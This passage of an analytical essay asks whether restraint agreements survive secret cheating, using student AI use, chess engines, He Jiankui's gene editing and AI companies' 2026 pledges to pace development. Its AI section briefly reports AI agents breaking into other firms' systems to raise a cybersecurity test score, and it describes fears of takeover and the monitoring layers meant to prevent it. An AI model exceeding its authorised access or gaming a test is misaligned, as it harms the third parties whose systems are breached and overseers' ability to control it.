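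*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025. Of these, 94 percent had used generative AI to help with assessed work, most often to explain concepts or summarise articles. Only 12 percent had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Fifteen percent considered this acceptable, so some of those who did it may not have thought they had anything to hide.

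A much larger study asked about cheating itself. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. They published the results in *Science* in May 2026. Like the researchers who studied doping, they questioned people indirectly to make honest answers easier. At least 9 percent of the students who used AI had cheated with it. The share was 7 percent among monthly users and 26 percent among daily users. Chirikov told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that these numbers are conservative, since students had to recognise that they had broken the rules. He also said the survey already felt dated.

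Shame may distort even anonymous answers. Researchers at the University of Chicago asked 338 undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60 percent said they used it, but 90 percent thought the average student did. The researchers suspect that students underreport their own use. When they showed the gap to another 98 undergraduates, many said that admitting to AI use would make a person look lazy or unable to do the work. The Hechinger Report suggests that students may also overestimate their peers' use because they see chatbots open on other people's laptops.

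The two explanations have different consequences for an agreement that depends on people believing others are keeping it. If students are overestimating how much others use AI, a university could reassure them with the true figure. Colleges in the United States publicised that most students drink moderately, and some public health officials say that heavy drinking then declined. If students are lying about their own use, publishing the true figure would confirm what everyone suspected and could make the agreement collapse faster. In the British survey, about one student in seven said that other students' use of AI made them more likely to use it too.

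### What people lose by admitting it

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether workers are right to expect a worse reputation if they admit to using AI. They ran four experiments with about 4,400 people, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 participants imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone about it.

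In the second experiment, 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They judged the AI users lazier and less competent than both other groups, so they objected to AI in particular, not just to getting help.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the person they picked performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

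All four samples came from the internet, and the participants judged strangers on a few lines of description. Reif said the effect might be weaker for someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work. In an experiment described in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Reviewers who believed this rated the author's competence 9 percent lower.

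Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found larger effects on trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had checked the output or that AI had only proofread it. It fell most when somebody else exposed the user.

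Schilke and Reimann argue in *The transparency dilemma* (2025) that people see AI use as less legitimate, and they found that disclosing it reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. This is less hopeful than the third experiment by Reif and colleagues, in which frequent AI users tended to favour other users. The two findings are compatible, because a manager can want to hire someone who works fast with AI and still trust them a little less.

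The penalty also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise AI use much more for social tasks that bind people together than for writing code or organising a schedule. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, summarised in National Affairs' *Selling advice*, readers rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped, and several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. A slow society would presumably care most about such tasks, where the effort is part of what people value.

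### What workers do when someone is watching

Most of these studies measure opinions about imaginary people. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would later help choose 30 percent of them for a second job at double the pay. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

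Workers switched in 30.5 percent of cases when they expected their AI use to remain private, and in 26.2 percent when it was visible. Their accuracy also fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when their AI use was visible. They gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent on the machine, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records didn't help either.

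Their fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked people down for following the AI, although the raters' pay depended only on their partner's accuracy. Accepting three more of the AI's recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong did.

Visible use fell by about a seventh without any ban or fine, which is partly good news for a group that wants to adopt AI slowly. But Almog's freelancers could protect their image only by using the AI less, because they couldn't hide what the platform recorded. A student at home can use AI and close the tab before anyone comes in.

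Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had people count emojis in a grid for a bonus of up to £1, and let some of them get the answers from a language model. In the second stage, 491 people in the United Kingdom received 40 pence each and could spend part of it to destroy other people's bonuses, with each penny spent destroying five pence. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of anyone who had used the model for every task, which cost them about 7 pence each. The model was an official part of the task, so these users hadn't broken any rule. Some of the destruction may have had nothing to do with AI, because a few people in games of this kind destroy money for no obvious reason.

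Participants also gave harsher punishments to people who said they hadn't used the model than to people who verifiably hadn't. Someone who truthfully says they abstained is therefore punished more because other people lie. Schelling's polluted pond has the same problem, since nobody can show that they never polluted it. At high levels of use, though, participants punished observed use more than admitted use, so people may have received a little credit for admitting it.

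### Why disclosure rules reward the people who break them

Many employers and universities respond by asking people to declare their use of AI. Suppose Anna can write a report that earns her 100 points of credit, or use AI to write a better one that earns 130. If she admits to using AI, her readers take off 40 points. If she hides it and somebody exposes her, she loses 60 points. The numbers are illustrative, but Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed is worse than admitting to AI use.

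| What Anna does | Credit she can expect |
|---|---|
| Writes the report herself | 100 |
| Uses AI and admits it | 90 |
| Uses AI and hides it | 130 − 60p |

Here p is the chance that somebody exposes her. Hiding is better than writing the report herself if p is below one half, and better than admitting it if p is below two thirds. If c is the cost of admission and e the cost of exposure, hiding beats disclosure whenever

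p < c/e.

Anna's 30-point gain from AI doesn't appear in this condition because she keeps it either way. A weakly enforced disclosure rule therefore takes 40 points from honest users and nothing from most dishonest ones. Honest users may also become dishonest, since they can see colleagues who declare nothing getting the credit.

Harsher penalties for hidden AI use would help. If Anna could lose 200 points when exposed, she would do better to admit her AI use once the chance of exposure passed one in five. But harsher penalties bring back the problem of punishing innocent people on weak evidence, as in sport. The alternative is to penalize people less for admitting it. If readers stopped caring whether she had used AI, Anna would have no reason to hide it, but she would also have no reason to write the report herself. An office may be happy with that result, but a group that has agreed to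 hold back on AI can't be, because its members would stop hiding their AI use only by giving up the restraint they had agreed to.

### Detection and its casualties

AI detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Chirikov says that newer detectors are better at finding AI-generated text, but that services called humanizers rewrite it to look human. He expects "a never-ending battle". Even when a teacher is sure that a student used AI, proving it takes longer than proving ordinary plagiarism, where the teacher can point to the original.

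A detector also examines only the finished text. If a student asks a chatbot to solve a problem, studies the solution and writes it out in their own words, the text may contain no machine-written sentences. The LessWrong commenter's defector, who actually learns the material, is even harder to detect.

Statistical evidence can be much stronger. In March 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave his advanced class at Brown University a take-home, closed-book midterm, after a shooting on campus had left many students afraid to sit in a classroom. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that the 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, and 40 of them got full marks. Earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80 on easier exams. Dozens of students answered one problem with the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT gave, although there was a much simpler proof.

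Serrano announced that the final would be in person and that only the final would count if its results looked very different from the midterm's. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more missed the final, according to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*. Twenty-two of those 27 students had scored 100 on the midterm. The 59 who took the final averaged 48, and 19 failed.

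The drop from 96 to 48 is an imprecise measure of how much the students had cheated. Serrano had never taught more than 30 students in this course before, and the take-home format may have attracted weaker ones who would have struggled anyway. But a weaker class makes an average of 96 on a harder paper even more suspicious. Serrano counts at least 50 cheats, which seems plausible given the shared proof and the departures.

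The evidence shows more clearly that many students cheated than which ones did. Serrano's remedy suited this evidence because he could discard the midterm without accusing anyone in particular. However, honest students who had done well on it also lost their marks.

Where universities rely on suspicion of individual students, honest students change how they write. In the British survey, 42 percent of students said that the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 percent a year earlier. Some students who don't use AI at all also worry. One student described the "anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays", and another reported constant worry despite never having used AI for an assignment. A third student thought that people who write well are often accused. If that is right, students have a reason to write slightly worse than they can.

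### Supervised exams and open permission

Princeton students began taking exams without supervision in 1893, under an honour code that they had asked for themselves. This was about as close as a large institution gets to a voluntary agreement among people who know each other. In a recent survey, 29.9 percent of Princeton students admitted to cheating on at least one exam or assignment, mostly with AI. In May 2026, the faculty voted to put a supervisor in every exam room from 1 July.

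Supervised exams make it much harder to use a chatbot secretly, while leaving students free to use AI when they study. Serrano has also stopped counting homework towards grades and permanently dropped take-home exams. The Brown results suggest that supervised exams can reveal gaps in knowledge that take-home work conceals, although one course can't show whether students will learn more as a result.

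Chirikov worries that such exams leave no room for spending three weeks stuck on a research problem, a kind of struggle he considers part of how people learn. Universities that keep long assignments face grade inflation instead. Grove reports in *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* on Chirikov's finding that grades have risen much more in degrees where AI can do more of the work. If nearly everyone gets a top grade, employers learn little from it, and students who did the work unaided can't prove that they did.

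Other teachers openly allow AI. Alex Kale, one of the Chicago researchers, now gives his students explicit instructions on using and experimenting with it, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. He thinks students are in an impossible position, because they feel they need AI to keep up while professors and classmates treat it as shameful. Permission removes the reason to lie, but there is little evidence yet on how it affects learning.

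Stephenson and Armstrong recommend using some assessments that exclude AI and others that require it. Britain seems to be moving in this direction. About 65 percent of students say that assessment has changed a lot because of AI, and the share who feel that their university encourages them to use it rose from 28 to 36 percent in a year. The mixed approach is easier to enforce than a general ban, because a university only has to keep AI out of a three-hour exam rather than out of everything a student does for three years. Nobody has found a similarly practical way to keep AI out of an essay that takes a month to write.

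### Chess after the machines won

Chess players settled on much the same arrangement long before universities did. Engines, which are programs that calculate chess moves, have been stronger than the best humans for about two decades. The rules ban them during ordinary games, but players may use them as much as they like beforehand. When two grandmasters meet, both have memorised long sequences of moves from engine analysis.

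Chess players have agreed only that each person will choose their own moves for a few hours, which is narrower than an agreement to adopt advanced AI slowly together. They haven't agreed to learn slowly or to leave the game's secrets undiscovered, and engines have already changed how they all play. During a game, an engine's help also ends when the player stops consulting it, whereas 20 extra IQ points would stay with them.

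The keen chess player in the 2023 discussion, who enjoys the game more because of engines, could keep studying with one even if cheating were widespread. But competition requires honest opponents, and players also have to believe their opponents are honest. A player who suspects every good move loses much of the fun, even if nobody is cheating.

Online opponents can play alone at home and run an engine in another window. Chess.com, the largest chess site, estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14 percent of its players ever cheat. At that rate, someone who plays 30 games a month against randomly chosen opponents would meet a cheater about once every two years, even if cheaters used an engine in every game. If the true rate were 1 percent, it would be about once every three months. It is unclear which rate is closer to the truth, because the estimate comes from the company that runs the games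 and covers all players, including many who seldom play. Chess.com also said it had caught dozens of grandmasters, and that four players in the world's top 100 had confessed.

Chess.com looks for cheats by comparing their moves with an engine's choices, along with other signs that it keeps partly secret. This works well against someone who copies the engine all game. It is harder to catch a strong player, who may need help only once or twice, at a turning point, because a couple of excellent moves look much like talent. When Chess.com does ban someone, it can give rating points back to the people who lost to them, which undoes some of the loss of rank. An employer who discovers that the person they hired cheated can rarely do as much for the candidate who didn't get the job.

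Players are easier to watch when they meet in person, because organisers can confiscate phones and search people. The Latvian-Czech grandmaster Igors Rausis reached an exceptionally high rating in his late fifties. In 2019, he admitted to cheating after someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

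In the best-known dispute, the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis in September 2022 and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com then published a 72-page report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money, but it found no direct evidence that he had cheated in person. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who checks games for FIDE, also found no sign of in-person cheating when he analyzed Niemann's recent play.

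Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann back onto the site, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their St. Louis game. FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason. Niemann's online record gave people reason to suspect him, but if he played honestly that day, he had no way to prove it.

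## The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Nobody had announced such a birth before, and most scientists in the field thought it was too early to try. He Jiankui broke a norm of his profession in secret but always planned to make the result public, whereas students, athletes and chess players who cheat usually hope that nobody will ever find out.

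An edit to an early embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Doctors already edit patients' cells to treat illnesses such as sickle cell disease, which is much less controversial because the patients' children don't inherit the change.

### What scientists had agreed

The consensus came from an international summit in Washington in December 2015, whose hosts included the American and Chinese academies of sciences. The organising committee wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Scientists could edit embryos in the laboratory but shouldn't use edited embryos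 to start a pregnancy. The committee wanted the field to revisit the question regularly and acknowledged that each nation had the authority to make its own rules.

The statement wasn't binding. Twelve committee members had written it, and other scientists hadn't promised to follow it. National rules varied in force. Many European countries banned the practice, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) couldn't consider an application to try it. In China, guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting an edited embryo, but Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that the guidelines weren't legally binding.

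In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies reported that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. He Jiankui later told one of its members, the bioethicist Alta Charo, that he had complied with all the criteria. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019), the fullest account of the affair, describes a disagreement over how much this vagueness mattered. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut thinks that scientific leaders failed to draw a clear enough line. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR’d Babies?* (2019), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely argues that the field in effect already had a moratorium with no end date, because it had set conditions for going ahead and hadn't met them.

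Charo is probably right about this man. Chinese investigators concluded, without publishing evidence, that he had forged his ethics approval, and someone who sincerely thinks he meets the criteria has little reason to forge anything. But vague conditions make it easier for other people to persuade themselves that they have met them. An agreement to adopt more powerful AI "once it is safe" would have the same weakness.

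### What he tried to do and what he achieved

The CCR5 gene carries the instructions for a protein on the surface of immune cells that HIV uses to enter them. Some people naturally lack 32 base pairs, or letters, of the gene, which can make them resistant to the virus. He Jiankui wanted to give embryos similar protection with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, and the errors can disable the gene.

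He enrolled eight couples from June 2017. In each, the man had HIV and the woman didn't. The children were in little danger of catching the virus from their fathers, because clinics can wash it out of sperm before fertilisation, and his team did so. The edit was supposed to protect them from infection later in life and spare them the discrimination their parents had suffered. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, told him in an email that this wasn't a real unmet medical need and that the treatment added to fear of HIV.

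The editing largely failed. According to Chen and colleagues, neither twin had the 32-letter deletion, and the procedure changed other parts of their DNA by mistake. One twin still had a working copy of the gene, so she wasn't protected even by He Jiankui's own account. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019. He Jiankui has said the children are healthy, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

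An athlete who dopes mostly endangers his own health. Here the children bore the medical risk, and they couldn't refuse it.

### Sixty people who didn't tell

At a meeting in California in early 2017, He Jiankui said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to do it. That July, when the trial was already under way, he told a conference that the field should go "slow and with caution". He kept his trial secret, unlike the hockey players who voted for compulsory helmets but played without them in public.

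He Jiankui was much less careful in private. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. Several objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent over half an hour telling He why the experiment was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. When He Jiankui emailed Craig Mello the news of the pregnancy in April 2018, Mello replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, had advised him against the experiment, but now wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

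None of them alerted the public. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. Greely adds that scientists rely on confidentiality to discuss unpublished work, and that people who inform on a colleague may lose collaborators or face a lawsuit. Porteus considered telling someone but didn't know whom. An American who suspected a scientist in Shenzhen had no obvious place to report him, whereas Vitaly Stepanov could at least take his evidence of Russian doping to WADA.

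Chen and colleagues argue that an earlier disclosure might have prevented the pregnancies, and that scientists have a professional duty to report such work even if doing so causes them some harm. They favour an international body to receive reports. Greely also leans towards creating one, but warns that jealous rivals and disgruntled coworkers would report to it too.

### How the secret came out

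Chinese investigators dated the start of the project to June 2016, which gives a detection lag of about 29 months. Ferrell had planned to release the news a month or two after a second summit in Hong Kong, with a scientific paper and an exclusive Associated Press story. But He Jiankui had described the trial in an official Chinese registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published the story just before the summit opened. The Associated Press then ran its account, and He Jiankui posted five unfinished videos on YouTube.

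He may have filed the entry because medical journals generally expect researchers to register clinical trials. If so, he exposed the work by filing paperwork he needed to get credit for it.

The *People's Daily* website published an article celebrating a "historical breakthrough", then deleted it as condemnation spread. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

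### Did he do it for fame?

China's state news agency reported that He Jiankui had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". That is weak evidence by itself, because the authorities had supported his career and had reason to blame him alone. His own words are more convincing. In his ethics application, he predicted a great achievement in science and medicine, and compared it with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. Greely thinks he expected people to hail him as a hero, or at least a pioneer. He also hired a full-time publicist before the births, which fits that reading.

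Money may have mattered to He Jiankui too. Chen and colleagues report that he owned or held large stakes in several companies, and he discussed opening a clinic with an American fertility doctor. Ferrell says he cared little for luxury and saw money as a way to get things done.

He probably felt some real sympathy for the families as well. In one video he rejected editing for intelligence or sporting ability as "not love". But if he had mainly wanted to help these couples have healthy children, he could have washed the sperm and left the embryos alone, though that would not have won him a place in history.

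### Secrets that have to end

He Jiankui could hide the preparation, but he had to reveal the result to gain any prestige from it, because being first is a positional good that other people have to award. Once he revealed it, his colleagues could refuse to give him that prestige.

Suppose the acclaim is worth R to a scientist, condemnation would cost him F, and a is the chance that his colleagues applaud. His expected gain from going ahead is

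aR − (1 − a)F,

which is positive whenever a is greater than F/(R + F). If acclaim is worth 45 points and condemnation costs 5, he needs only a 10 percent chance of applause. If condemnation costs 45, he needs a chance above one half. The probability that an inspector catches him doesn't appear, because he plans to confess. If he is certain that nobody will applaud, no prize is big enough to tempt him, even when there are no inspectors at all.

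This is why Greely called for scientists to shun He Jiankui, journals to reject his papers and funders to turn him away. Greely wants ambitious scientists to see such an experiment as career suicide. Martin Cline had already lost positions and grants after carrying out unapproved gene therapy trials in 1980. But such a warning only works on people who believe it applies to them. Bill Efcavitch, another adviser, thought He Jiankui was much more likely to be demonised than celebrated and had asked him why he would risk his career, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway.

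Scientists can also refuse credit more easily when the work is bad. If He Jiankui had cured two girls of a fatal disease and left them healthy, many scientists would have found it hard to keep shunning him, and the next person to try might count on that. Withholding credit also comes too late to undo the experiment, because the children already exist by then.

Someone who secretly asks an AI for 20 IQ points never has to confess, because they get the rewards while it is still a secret. A longer detection lag therefore gives Anna more rounds at 15 points, whereas a scientist who wants to be known as the first just waits longer for recognition.

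Gene editing could move from one kind of secrecy to the other. Suppose a clinic could reliably raise a child's intelligence. The hundredth couple to pay for it would have no scientific fame to gain and good reason to keep quiet. If the edit copied a variant that many people have naturally, an investigator might not detect it without comparing the child's DNA with the parents'. The clinic would still need to find customers, so some people would know. But shunning its scientists at conferences would do little to stop it, because the customers would be paying for their child's advantage and wouldn't care who got the credit.

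### Calls for a moratorium, and new companies

The 2018 summit condemned the experiment and repeated that clinical use was irresponsible. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that several prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, responded by calling in *Nature* for a moratorium.

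In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). That November, they repeated the call and asked regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone working outside the established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). That would hurt a scientist like He Jiankui much more than a company with private backers and paying customers.

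Such companies now exist. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had been quietly working towards a baby from an edited embryo. Its backers include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its executives had privately said they had found an interested couple. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said the company wouldn't bring a baby to term until research showed the method was safe, according to KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

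Cathy Tie, who was briefly married to He Jiankui, took the opposite approach to publicity. She told NPR (2025) that her company, Manhattan Genomics, would work "in the light, with transparency". It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has also shut down, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*.

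American law hasn't changed. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin was testing its technology on cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. He Jiankui, who left prison in 2022, has gone "from repentant to defiant" (Stein, 2025) and says he will resume his work on gene-edited babies.

### Why nobody seems to have repeated it

No other gene-edited births have come to light, although someone could be keeping one secret. He Jiankui's prison sentence may be one reason, since it showed scientists in China that the state would act, and the law there is now stricter. But the threat of punishment in China doesn't deter a San Francisco company that is considering working in the United Arab Emirates, and at least three start-ups took an interest in embryo editing after his release.

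Lost prestige may explain more of the restraint among academics, who need journals, grants and colleagues. He Jiankui was also the first to create gene-edited babies, so the next scientist to do it would take most of the same risk for less fame. But Scientific American reports that some people took the twins' birth, with no known health problems, as a sign that embryo editing is safe. A cheat's apparent success can therefore weaken a norm even while he is in prison for breaking it.

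Greely now emphasises weak demand. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarises a talk in which Greely said there was no good use for the technique, little money in it and plenty of political resistance. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. If a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease, so the chance that four embryos all do is 1 in 256.

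Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit a genetic disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to such couples. The numbers are larger elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples are at risk of passing on sickle cell disease.

Demand for enhancement could be far greater. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry said there was no real benefit in using embryo editing against disease, and that 99 percent of the people in the room wanted smarter babies or something similar. He was speaking to enthusiasts, so the figure is weak evidence of what parents in general want. More importantly, nobody can sell parents a smarter baby yet. Experts doubt that editing would work for traits as complex as intelligence, and even a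 simple edit may reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so it can't be sure before the pregnancy what the editing changed.

Most of the restraint therefore seems best explained by the lack of a product that people want, while prison and disgrace deterred the few who would have gone ahead for glory. The timing supports this. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards clinics until several companies appeared in 2025. The penalties hadn't become lighter by then, but the editing tools had become more precise. If this explanation is right, the norm has lasted partly because breaking it offered most people very little, whereas an AI that could safely add 20 IQ points would offer something many of them want.

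## AI companies that agree to pace themselves

Embryo-editing companies lose little by holding back, because they have little to sell yet. AI companies already sell products that many people use, so a company that slows down alone can expect to lose customers and investors to its rivals. In 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies nevertheless said that the industry should slow down.

### The calls to slow down

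On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

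A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had already shaken people who favoured speed by breaking into other companies' systems, including those of the AI firm Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

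Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

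His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on other people.

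Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) said it was unclear how far any of them would go in imposing limits.

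### Who would gain from a slower race

Some critics suspect that the leaders want to protect their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf opposes letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, is instead wary of government regulation. He calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules hurt competitors.

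Amodei had answered this charge in August, telling critics that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). Whether a rule does so depends on its details. A limit on only the most capable models burdens the leaders most, but a rich company can more easily afford an expensive audit that every developer must pass. If every company slows down by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, which benefits whoever is ahead. The companies that start furthest behind have the most reason to resent such an agreement, as do the least able members of a group that freezes everyone's abilities.

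### What the companies have agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a joint agreement. Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

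None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

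In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. In early December he proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report.

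| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A slower pace for the whole industry | Heads of the four biggest companies have endorsed it |
| Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic has started |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei has proposed it |
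| Common limits on capability | Pachocki has proposed them |

The companies have therefore agreed on how to check their safety work, but not on how fast to proceed. Lawfare quotes an earlier offer from Anthropic, which said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an offer requires little of a company until somebody can check compliance, when it would become a real commitment.

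### A model of two companies

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, so a company that races for a year gains one unit, and a company that spends the year at half speed gains half a unit.

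A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If neither company's capability is above the threshold, there is no risk. Once either company goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The chance of disaster depends only on the more capable company, so a company that stays below the threshold is still in danger if its rival goes above it.

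Until a disaster, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(aA − bB).

Here *a* is how much a company gains from its own progress, and *b* is how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *a* is larger than *b*, so both companies earn more if they advance together.

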